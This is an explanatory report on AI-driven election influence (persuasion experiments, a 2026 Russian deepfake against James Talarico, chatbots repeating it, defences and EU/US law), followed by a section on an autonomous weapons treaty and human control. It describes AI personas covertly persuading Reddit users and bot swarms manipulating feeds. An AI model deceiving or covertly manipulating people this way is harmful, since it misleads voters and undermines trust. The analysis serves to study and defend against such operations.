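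On the same day, Hause Lin and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* about real elections. Before the 2024 American election, 2,306 people talked to a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The models were much less persuasive when researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence. In all three countries, models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims.

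People's ratings of a candidate can change without changing how they vote. A Trump supporter whose rating of Harris rises from 10 to 14 will almost certainly still vote for Trump. The larger shifts in Canada and Poland could matter more, especially among people who were close to undecided.

### A paid conversation and a passing post

Participants in these studies had agreed to take part, were paid, and read the model's replies without interruption from the other side. People scrolling through a feed have made no such agreement, may look at a post for only a second, and see rival messages around it.

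Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a 200-word message without a conversation. The conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive, but the message still had a substantial effect on people who read it. Most people scrolling through a feed don't read such messages. If only two in 100 do, and the message moves each of them by six points, the average shift across all 100 is 0.12 points.

In experiments with 10,417 people, Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. Including the cost of finding an audience, they estimated that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for traditional methods, but would be much harder to expand. Few voters will volunteer to argue with a campaign's chatbot, so a campaign can't add viewers as easily as it can with video ads, where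 it can buy a million views in an afternoon.

A covert persona could avoid this problem by joining an existing conversation. The closest test of this is the University of Zurich's secret experiment on Reddit. The researchers reported in an unpublished draft that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. But people post in the forum they used because they want to hear counter-arguments, so they should be easier to persuade than most. No published experiment has tested a persona that befriends someone for six months before mentioning politics.

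### Reasons for doubt

Renée DiResta, who studied influence campaigns at the Stanford Internet Observatory until 2024, asks in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) whether campaigns that use AI to make more and better propaganda change public opinion. The strongest reason to doubt that they do comes from Russia's campaign during the 2016 US election. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the election and checked which Russian posts had appeared in their feeds. They found no measurable relationship between seeing the posts and changes in people's opinions or voting.

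In the last month before the vote, these users' feeds contained an average of about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The Russian posts also went mostly to strong Republicans, who had already chosen their candidate. AI could multiply the number of posts, but they could still be outnumbered by other political content and still go mostly to people who have already decided.

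Even open campaigning changes few votes. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on advertising, door-knocking and other contact with American voters. Their best estimate of the persuasive effect in a general election was zero. Campaigns did better when they contacted people long before election day or put unusual effort into finding persuadable voters. AI might make those voters cheaper to find.

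These studies make a large effect unlikely but can't exclude a small one. About 78,000 votes across three states decided the 2016 election, and a survey of 1,500 people could easily miss an effect of that size.

### Influence without persuasion

A campaign might also succeed by changing what people talk about. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University measured this for Storm-1516, the Russian operation whose stories NewsGuard had tested on chatbots. They describe their method in the interview *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026).

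The Clemson team followed 11 false stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife. One claimed that she had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, so the researchers could count posts on X that contained both words and compare them with all posts about him. On average, a story accounted for 8 per cent of posts about Zelenskyy in the week after it appeared.

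That is a large share for an invented story, but it did not last all year. If each story had disappeared after a week, the 11 would have made up only about 1 per cent of the conversation over the year and a half. The word count also includes posts by people who were mocking or correcting the story. Warren and Linvill argue that politicians may mistake what people are discussing for what they believe. This is plausible, but the posts can't show whether any politician did.

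There is better evidence that false signs of approval affect people. Lev Muchnik and colleagues (2013) secretly gave random comments on a news site one extra positive vote as soon as they appeared. The comments' final ratings averaged 25 per cent higher than those of unaltered comments. Fake negative votes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them. A persona swarm could similarly give a post its first hundred approving replies. The experiment measured ratings, though, and people may like a comment without changing how they vote in elections.

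Distrust is harder to measure. Schroeder and colleagues warn that some operators may welcome exposure, because news of a fake campaign can make people doubt genuine posts too. People can also dismiss real opponents as bots. Trust in the media and government was falling long before language models, so researchers would struggle to isolate AI's effect.

### A video in Texas

Early voting in Texas began on 19 October 2026. The next day an account on X posted two videos in which a man claimed that James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, had sexually assaulted him in 2012. The man named a school where Talarico had taught. The account used the name and photographs of a real former pupil, who told the fact-checking site Lead Stories that he was not the man in the videos and that Talarico had never abused him.

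The former pupil's denial is the best evidence that the accusation was false. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) also ran both videos through detection software, which rated them more than 99 per cent likely to be AI-generated. YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026) reports that Graphika, a company that tracks influence campaigns, attributed the videos to Storm-1516 with high confidence on 21 October. In 2024 the same operation spread a similar lie about Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president and another former teacher.

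The campaign needed little automation after the videos were made. The commentator Sellers (2026) writes in *Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video* that about 15 marketing bots reposted them, followed by larger political accounts, including one with more than 185,000 followers.

The release time, 10.10 a.m. in Texas, comes from the number X assigns to each post, which encodes when it was posted. Some of the later times come from archived web pages.

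| Texas time | Event | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October, 10.10 a.m. | The account posts the accusation | – |
| 21 October, morning | Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeat it in tests | Almost 24 hours |
| 21 October, 11.54 a.m. | The original post is apparently still online | Nearly 26 hours |
| 21 October, by 1.46 p.m. | NewsGuard's debunking is online | At most 27 hours 36 minutes |
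| 21 October, after 1.58 p.m. | Lead Stories publishes the former pupil's denial | At least 27 hours 47 minutes |
| 27 October | Copies of the video are still on X | One week |
| 3 November | Election day | Two weeks |

X suspended the account after about a day, but MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reports that some of the copies still online a week later had hundreds of shares.

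The video had more than 850,000 views in its first day. *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked* (Shalev, 2026), a post in a partisan newsletter, put the total at more than 1.3 million by election day. If the two counts cover the same posts, about two-thirds of the views came before the first debunking. X counts a view each time it shows someone a post, so the accusation reached fewer people than the number of views, and some of them may not have played the video.

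*Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026) reports that Talarico won, becoming the first Democrat since 1988 to win a Senate election in Texas. His win shows only that the video did not defeat him. A rough calculation suggests its effect on the result was small. If the 1.3 million views came from 650,000 people and a fifth of them were Texas voters, the video reached 130,000 voters. If 1 per cent of those voters (1,300) switched to Talarico's opponent, the margin would change by 2,600 votes, or 0.03 percentage points in an election with eight million votes. If 10 per cent switched, it would change by about 0.3 points, enough to decide a very close race.

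### Why the AI tools repeated the claim

On the morning after the release, NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did AI Overview, the summary Google shows above its search results, though the sources it cited did not mention the matter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, which reports these findings, says it is unclear whether the Russian operation was targeting chatbots or merely benefited from them.

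The posts were only a day old, so the tools probably found the claim by searching the web. A search for Talarico's name and the accusation would have returned the posts and reactions to them, but no reliable article saying that they were false. Researchers call such a gap a data void. The question was also hard to answer accurately because a video really had accused Talarico. The answer had to explain that the accuser was fake, which no fact-checker had yet established.

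Chatbots do much better with older stories. NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled in June, and every chatbot caught the false premise. By August, the tools could find weeks of reporting about the monastery. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, but the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*).

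An AI tool could handle the first day better by telling users that it has found only unverified posts. The Council on Foreign Relations recommends this and notes that many search engines already warn users when sources are limited. The warning would sometimes appear on true stories too, including a real victim's first public account of abuse. That seems acceptable, because the tool would still show the story and withhold only its judgment of whether the story is true.

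### How late corrections come

The delay in Texas was slightly longer than usual. Chengcheng Shao and colleagues (2016) found that people typically began sharing fact-checks 10 to 20 hours after the false claims they addressed. An ordinary post on Twitter got half its views within about 80 minutes, according to a 2023 study by Jürgen Pfeffer and colleagues. If attention kept halving at that rate, 99 per cent of the views would come within nine hours. Posts that spread from one large account to another last longer, which is why the Texas video could still gain hundreds of thousands of views after the debunking.

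X relies partly on Community Notes, which are corrections written by volunteers. X displays a note if people who usually disagree both rate it helpful. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that reposts of a false post fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared. Over the post's whole life, though, the note reduced reposts by only about 12 per cent, because most sharing had already happened.

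Fact-checkers can't cut this delay to minutes without making more mistakes. Lead Stories had to find and interview the former pupil. The fake account and the people who reposted it needed no such checks. But if operators reuse old stories, officials can warn voters before the next lie appears. After the Walz video, they could have told Texas voters in September to expect fake accusations from supposed former pupils. Such warnings risk making voters suspicious of genuine accusers.

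### A quieter federal government

In October 2024 a fake video appeared to show someone destroying postal ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. The next day the FBI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly said that Russia had made it. By the evening of 2 November 2026, 13 days after the Talarico video, Shalev could find no public statement from any of these agencies that named Russia. CISA did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the video.

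*Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites officials and others who say that cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies had weakened before the 2026 vote. States run American elections but don't gather intelligence abroad, so they depend on federal agencies to tell them whether a rumour comes from a foreign government.

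The intelligence agencies knew about the Russian campaign. On 21 October the two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees said that a briefing had described Russian misinformation against their party's candidates, according to KSL's *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation*. They also said their access to intelligence had improved under the new intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*. The public heard about the campaign within a day, but from politicians whose party was the target, which gave Republicans a reason to discount the warning.

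A faster official response can also do harm. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election 12 days after the vote, largely because intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the winner, Călin Georgescu. The documents did not show how many votes the campaign had changed. Journalists later reported that a rival Romanian party had paid for part of the campaign. The court stopped a possibly tainted result from standing, but it also cancelled millions of valid votes on evidence the public could barely examine.

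### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to look for coordination. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to scan live traffic for accounts that behave too similarly, with outside audits. Platforms then don't have to judge whether each post is true, but they must constantly monitor what people do online, and they can mistakenly flag real movements. An analysis earlier in October counted 605 copied or nearly identical posts on X that spread a false rumour about Talarico and a hospital, but it found no independent proof of coordination, according to IBTimes UK's *MAGA X Accounts Accused of 'Manufacturing' James Talarico's Hospital Scandal* (2026).

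Even an accurate detector would flag many real people. Suppose 100,000 of a platform's 100 million accounts belong to swarms, and the software catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging one real account in 200. If the platform deleted every flagged account, it would remove 90,000 fake accounts and about 500,000 real ones. Limiting the spread of suspicious posts until a person had checked them would do less harm. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest an optional "AI shield" that lets users hide such posts, though swarms could file false reports to make it hide their opponents' posts.

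Platforms could instead ask users to prove that they are people. Phone verification is too cheap to stop a swarm. If each person could get only one credential, an operator who wanted 1,000 accounts would have to steal, rent or buy 1,000 credentials. Cryptography can let a website confirm that a user holds a valid credential without learning who they are. But someone has to issue the credentials, millions of people have no identity documents, and dissidents may not trust any issuer with a passport or an eye scan. Proof of personhood would make large swarms much more expensive, but it would hardly have hindered the Texas campaign, which needed one convincing account and about 15 bots.

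With content provenance, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how it made a video, and anyone can later check whether the file has changed. This helps a news agency prove that its footage is real. A missing record doesn't show that a video is fake, since most genuine videos have none and platforms often remove the data. The record can also endanger someone who films police violence if it includes their name or location.

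Chatbots are a poor substitute for such a record. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots tested by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

Schroeder and colleagues also propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would pool evidence and publish verified reports. It could help when one campaign uses several platforms, because each company sees only the activity on its own platform. It would need user data, which the proposal would limit to narrow, privacy-preserving inputs. It would also need protection from politicians. Stanford wound down much of its Internet Observatory in 2024, after lawsuits and a congressional investigation over claims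 that it helped censor conservatives. An observatory probably couldn't have attributed the Texas video faster than Graphika did, but people might have given its finding more weight than a private company's.

Limits on paid engagement would target the business behind many campaigns. Platforms could refuse to share advertising revenue with accounts that swarms promote, ignore fake likes when ranking posts, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. These measures restrict speech less than deletion does, although a wrongly flagged creator would lose income. They would have helped in Texas if the early reposts from marketing bots brought the video to larger accounts' attention, but nobody has shown that the reposts had this effect.

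Schroeder and colleagues think the most dangerous defence is AI agents that answer propaganda with clearly labelled counter-arguments. A government could use the same agents to drown out its critics. The researchers would allow these agents only under independent oversight and against verified manipulation.

### Laws in Europe and the United States

The European Union has gone furthest in turning such ideas into law. The transparency duties in its AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Developers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form, though lawmakers gave the makers of older systems a few extra months. Developers must also ensure that people are told when they are talking to a chatbot. Professional users of AI must disclose any deepfakes they make. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed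 it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

A Russian operator running an open-weight model will not add a label. Even when people see labels, they may do little to make a message less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written policy arguments with different labels. Most people believed the labels, but messages labelled as AI-written were just as persuasive as the others. Labels could do more to reduce deception about who is speaking, since a deepfake of a pupil works only if viewers believe the pupil is real. For honest users, labelling mostly means extra work and some suspicion of harmless content.

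The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections, and to give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Critics, including the American government, say that large fines push companies to remove lawful speech. Enforcement is also slow. The Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly for misleading users about which accounts it had verified and for obstructing researchers. Fines like this come too late to correct a lie during an election, though they can change how a platform prepares for the next one.

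Another EU law, in force since October 2025, requires detailed labels on political advertisements and restricts the use of personal data to target them. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. Their withdrawal made it harder for foreign campaigns to buy advertisements, but small parties also lost a cheap way to reach voters.

In the United States, constitutional protection for political speech leaves less room for such laws. In 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws against election deepfakes, one for violating free speech and the other for conflicting with a federal law that shields platforms. A deepfake advertisement about a Colorado state senator has also led to a court case, which CBS News covers in *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case*. Even a clear victory in that case would give courts power over domestic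 campaigns that they can identify and summon, but little over an anonymous account run from Russia.

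## What would a treaty on autonomous weapons prohibit, and would it help?

Most governments that want a treaty would ban some autonomous weapons and limit how armies use the rest. Such a treaty would hardly affect missile defences, but could outlaw a drone swarm that hunts people in a town. Checking compliance would be very hard, because a software update can turn a drone that needs human approval into one that doesn't. The elements that the CCW expert group agreed in September 2026 are not binding and are weaker than the Red Cross's proposal. The review conference in November did not mandate negotiations based on them.

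### Ban some, limit the rest

What diplomats call the "two-tier" approach would prohibit some types of autonomous weapon and restrict the design and use of others. A group of states endorsed it in the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published the best-known version in May 2021.

The ICRC would first ban unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects the user can't adequately understand, predict and explain. One example is a weapon whose software keeps learning after launch and may attack things nobody tested it on.

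It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording that covers any such weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. A target profile is the description the software searches for, such as the shape and heat of a human body. The ban would not protect the crew of a tank, because the profile describes the vehicle.

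The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of attacking civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. After the review conference, it renewed its call for a ban on such weapons in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

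All other autonomous weapons would remain legal within limits. Armies could use them only against "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships, which are military wherever they are. A bus carrying soldiers would not qualify, because it is a lawful target only while they are aboard, and they may have got off by the time a drone finds it. The ICRC would also limit how long a weapon searches, how large an area it covers and how many attacks it makes. It would keep these weapons away from civilians and require a person to supervise them and be able to switch them off.

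### What the expert group agreed

The expert group's December 2025 draft shared much of this approach. The group then removed or softened several parts before it adopted the elements.

| Issue | ICRC proposal | Expert group's draft, December 2025 | By adoption in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable effects | Ban the weapons | Ban use if the effects can't be anticipated and limited as the law requires | The United States opposed a separate ban; references to predictability and reliability removed |
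| Targeting people | Ban | No ban | No ban |
| Types of target | Military objectives by nature | Military objects only | Restriction removed |
| Duration, area and number of attacks | Limits required | Listed as ways to control a weapon's effects | Measures for exercising control remain |
| Human role | Supervision, with time to intervene | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
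| Making and selling unlawful weapons | Ban on developing weapons that target people | States to refrain from making or transferring weapons that can't be used lawfully | Paragraph removed |
| Responsibility | Stays with people | Stays with people | Measures on responsibility and accountability remain |

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists other references that were lost, including those to ethics, explainability, and the design and development of weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told a later meeting that the elements still require people to be able to understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances.

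The change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement" could matter because "human" could describe both words in the old order but describes only "judgement" in the new one. A state might therefore argue that a timer in the software counts as control. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new because the text makes clear that people exercise the control.

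The core of the requirement, as Pakistan's delegate described it two days before adoption, is that a person must judge, from the effects they expect, whether using the weapon will comply with humanitarian law (United Nations, transcript of *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 listed practical measures for this, including a responsible chain of command, limits on targets, time, area and the number of attacks, and a way to deactivate the weapon or make it destroy itself. The weapon also had to be unable to significantly change its mission without a person's involvement.

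States would decide almost everything else. The draft put no number on any limit, so an army could call a two-hour search of a whole town "limited". It also didn't require a person to approve each attack. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said before the adoption that the text does not demand constant direct control and that a weapon may act within limits a person authorised earlier. Russia wants each state to choose its own form of control. The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", gives states similar discretion. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) calls this wording a "deliberate decision to permit weapons" that use software to choose targets.

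### A missile defence with seconds to fire

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) describes three kinds of human control. People can limit the weapon itself, for instance to certain targets and a certain time. They can control the surroundings, for instance by keeping civilians or friendly aircraft away. Or they can supervise the weapon and intervene, which is the only kind of control that needs a person during the attack.

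A warship's automatic gun might, for example, have to stop a missile flying five metres above the sea at 300 metres per second. Before switching on the automatic mode, the captain limits the gun to objects that are within five kilometres, below 100 metres, faster than 200 metres per second and heading for the ship. The missile crosses those five kilometres in 17 seconds, too quickly for anyone to investigate it, but the captain has already ruled out most mistakes. The limits exclude airliners, which cruise at about 250 metres per second but at an altitude of 10,000 metres, and fly much more slowly when they come in to land.

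A friendly fighter flying low and fast would still fit the description, so the captain has to know where friendly aircraft are, warn their pilots to stay away, and switch off the automatic mode when this is no longer possible. Nearby ships are also at risk. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the American frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of decoy strips released by the battleship *Missouri*, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*.

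Both texts would allow this gun because a missile is a military objective by nature and has nobody inside, the gun covers a small area for a short time, and a sailor can turn it off. The gun falls under the expert group's definition, but that does not mean it is banned. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) similarly argue that one strict rule for all autonomous weapons would be a mistake, because milder control can be enough for some defences against rockets and missiles.

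When there is no time for people to approve each attack, they can still exercise control beforehand, provided that what they knew when they switched the weapon on stays true until they switch it off. This condition is much easier to meet at sea, where few things resemble a missile, than in a town.

### A drone swarm searching a town

Suppose a commander sends 20 drones to search a town for two hours and destroy any rocket launcher they find. The town has 2,000 vehicles, ten of them launchers. The software recognises 90 per cent of launchers and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for a launcher, which would be a good result in a test. The drones would attack nine launchers and about ten civilian vehicles, so more than half of their targets would be civilian.

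| Limit set before launch | Launchers attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Whole town, no limit on attacks | 9 | 10 |
| Whole town, at most five attacks | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| One yard with ten launchers and two civilian vehicles | 9 | 0.01 |

Capping the number of attacks reduces deaths, but about half of those killed are still civilians. Limiting the same software's search to a yard that planners have watched all morning almost eliminates the error. "Limits" can therefore protect civilians a great deal or very little, depending on which ones the commander chooses.

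There is also less reason to let the swarm act alone than the ship, which has to respond to a missile 17 seconds away. The swarm would report 19 possible launchers in two hours. A person who spent three minutes on each would need just under an hour, and a drone can circle while it waits. Requiring approval would still have real military drawbacks: a person could not approve a strike if jamming cut the link, and some launchers might drive off during the delay.

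The ICRC's rules would forbid the search of the whole town, because civilians are present. They would also forbid any swarm that searched for armed people, who might be soldiers, police officers or farmers with hunting rifles. The expert group's elements would not explicitly forbid either. The commander would have to judge whether the expected effects were lawful, and nobody could honestly approve a search in which half the attacks hit civilians. But that judgement depends on the figures the commander has, and a commander who knew only that the software was "99.5 per cent accurate" on civilian vehicles might approve the search.

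*Taming Killer Robots*, an American military paper by Cook, calls the standard of "meaningful human control" useless without more detail and suggests testing it by time, geography and discernment. The ship's gun passes all three tests because it runs briefly, covers a small area and encounters few objects it could mistake for a missile. The swarm in the town fails at least the discernment test.

It is also hard to say which parts of a swarm count as the weapon. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, while the adopted definition covers components "operating together". Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that this could include any sensor able to feed information to a weapon, even if the weapon works without it. An unarmed scout drone or a camera on a roof might then need the legal review that many states must give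 new weapons. Sari says it is unclear whether the group intended this.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia and the United States say the law already covers these weapons. An army may not attack civilians, launch indiscriminate attacks or cause excessive civilian harm, whatever tool it uses. At the final session the United States refused to support a separate ban on weapons with unpredictable effects, saying other rules already cover them. This is a serious argument, because a new rule that restates an old one in different words can weaken the original. Lawyers may assume the difference was deliberate and argue that the stricter version no longer applies.

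Cherry (2021) adds that, besides treaties, American procedures for buying, testing and reviewing weapons restrict the military. The paper concludes that existing law combined with responsible state policy is enough. The weakness is that policy may not stay responsible, since a government can change its own policy whenever it likes.

Supporters of new rules say the existing ones leave questions open. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty on the conduct of attacks, an army must call off an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military. The drafters in 1977 assumed that a pilot or gunner would be there to notice. If a drone's camera films children around a launcher and no person sees the video, it is unclear whether the children's presence has become apparent in the treaty's sense.

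The existing rules also differ from state to state. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it stated for the record that the expert group's references to what states "must" do apply to each country only to the extent of its own obligations. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches" if states keep interpreting the law separately.

Existing law would already forbid the careless search of the whole town, so a treaty that only repeated that law would add little. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would change more, because an army may now lawfully use an autonomous weapon against enemy soldiers if it can meet the general rules. A treaty could also require testing and numerical limits, which would make those rules easier to apply. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that in March several states wanted a binding requirement for human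 control across a weapon's whole life cycle.

### Who answers for an unlawful attack?

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do with any weapon, including the swarm. Convicting an individual would be harder, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. A commander who meant to hit launchers did not intend to hit ten civilian cars. The programmer did not choose the town, and the manufacturer may have warned that the software was unreliable among civilian traffic. A court might convict none of them, even though each made a decision that contributed to the deaths.

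Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, concludes that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have meaningful control. At the final session, Pakistan argued that accountability also depends on traceability and explainability, because an investigator needs to trace what the weapon did and explain why. The group later dropped both concepts. Russia had objected that nobody had defined them or shown how to apply them. This was a reason to write definitions, and Russia offered to help, but the group had only two days left.

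Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that someone always decides to use them. The American delegation objected to the phrase "attack by LAWS" and wanted "by means of LAWS", since a weapon is not a person and can't carry out an attack in the legal sense. The army can also assign responsibility in advance. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026) proposes that the US military do this under four headings: certification, authority, restriction and accountability. For the swarm, one officer might certify the software for open country, and another might authorise its use in a town. If the second officer had read the certificate, they could hardly claim they didn't know the risk.

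Human control does not guarantee accountability either. People made every decision when the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, but the US Navy punished nobody. The United States paid $61.8 million to the victims' families in 1996 without accepting legal responsibility. Autonomous weapons could make it harder to hold anyone accountable by spreading a decision among more people, though good records would reduce that difficulty.

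### Does a machine's decision offend dignity?

Some opponents would reject these weapons even if every attack were lawful. They hold that killing a person can be justified only if someone has weighed the reasons for it. Software compares a pattern of pixels with a stored pattern and can't understand what a death means. They argue that a person killed this way has been treated as an object. Lowering the error rate would not resolve this objection, because it also applies to a lawful attack on a soldier.

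The legal version of this argument rests on the Martens clause of 1899, under which people remain protected by the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. The ICRC invoked both in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) when it called for limits on autonomy, and the December 2025 draft included the clause. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon illegal without a treaty.

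Delegates at the 2017 talks disagreed about whether a machine could be programmed to act ethically, and some found the idea abhorrent, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 3*. But a strict test of dignity would rule out much ordinary killing in war as well as killing by machine. A gun crew that shells a trench 20 kilometres away, for example, knows nothing about the people in it. The crew has at least decided to attack that trench, whereas nobody has decided to attack the particular person an autonomous swarm finds. This difference is real, but the victim may care less about it than about the chance of surviving.

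A soldier trying to surrender has a better chance of surviving if a human pilot controls the drone, because the pilot can change their mind. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. The crew dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he reached Ukrainian lines alive. A designer could program a weapon to recognise raised hands, but not every way a frightened person might try to surrender.

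The dignity argument supports a ban on targeting people better than a ban on all autonomous weapons, since shooting down a missile violates nobody's dignity. But it doesn't easily explain the ICRC's exception for tanks, which have people inside. The exception makes more sense if the aim is to protect civilians, because civilians are much harder to tell from soldiers than cars are from tanks.

### Could autonomy spare civilians?

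Russia told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm to civilians. A reasonable argument for this is that a soldier at a checkpoint may shoot the driver of an approaching car out of fear, whereas an army could program a drone to wait, even at the risk of losing it. Software also doesn't get tired or seek revenge. It can safely take over in other dangerous work too. The American paper of 2018 describes a system that takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot.

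Whether an autonomous weapon killed fewer people would depend on what it replaced. An unguided artillery shell fired from far away can miss by 100 metres or more, so destroying one launcher in a town might take dozens of shells. An autonomous drone that carried a small charge and recognised the launcher correctly could kill far fewer people. But it could kill more if it replaced a drone whose pilot would have looked and called off the attack.

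No army has published combat data that compares these cases. Trials could at least measure how often the software attacks the wrong vehicle, but only if they included civilian traffic, smoke and decoys. A ban on targeting people, with limits on other uses, would preserve many of the possible benefits. An army could still use autonomous weapons against launchers outside towns, with a person approving attacks inside towns. A total ban would give up those benefits before anyone knew how large they were.

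### Could anyone verify a ban?

Inspectors can count missiles and measure nuclear material, but they would learn little from counting drones. Identical drones can carry software that waits for approval or software that does not, and an army could switch versions after an inspection. A ban on targeting people would also be hard to verify, because ordinary image software can already recognise people. One widely used public collection of training images includes people among its 80 categories, but not rocket launchers.

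Turkey also recorded its understanding that the expert group's elements don't require states to share source code or training data, which armies keep secret from their enemies.

Some clues are physical, such as the missing antennas on the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia. A treaty could require every armed drone that selects targets to carry a working link to a person. Investigators could then check wreckage for an antenna. A missing antenna would be a clear violation, though finding one wouldn't prove that anyone had used it.

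Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested another method in 2013. An army would keep a sealed record of each attack, including who authorised it, and give an international body only a short code computed from the record. Any later change to the record would produce a different code. If someone alleged an unlawful attack, the army would hand over that one record, and the body could check that nobody had altered it.

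Inspectors could also ask for a random sample of attack records. If one attack in 100 had no human approval, checking 300 records would give them a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such attack. The method fails if the army leaves attacks off the list or writes false records from the start. Even an accurate record proves only that a person approved the attack, not that they spent more than a few seconds on it.

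These measures could catch a government that cheated often, or reassure governments that had nothing to hide, but they could not stop a government from suddenly changing its weapons' software at the start of a war. So an army that fears such a change will probably want its own autonomous weapons ready, even if its country has signed the treaty.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

The ban on blinding lasers suggests that a treaty can work without inspections. CCW states agreed to the ban in October 1995, before any army had used such weapons widely. Earlier that year, China had offered for sale a laser weapon that could blind soldiers, and in October the United States cancelled one of its own. China, Russia and the United States all joined the treaty, which has no verification system, and no army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since.

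The laser ban was unusually easy to accept. It covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so armies kept their range-finders and the lasers that guide bombs. They gave up little, because they had other ways to stop an enemy soldier. The expert group's chair reasonably rejected this kind of test for autonomous weapons. A laser's power and optics usually show its purpose, but a general-purpose drone can become a weapon that finds and attacks people without looking any different.

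The 1997 landmine treaty banned anti-personnel mines, a weapon that armies valued. The ICRC took the phrase "presence, proximity or contact" from that treaty, and a mine is a very simple machine that attacks whoever steps on it. More than 160 states joined and destroyed over 55 million mines. Recorded casualties from mines and similar explosives fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to nine a day in 2013, though clearance and the end of several wars also contributed. The United States never joined but used almost no anti-personnel mines after 1991, which suggests a ban can influence countries outside it.

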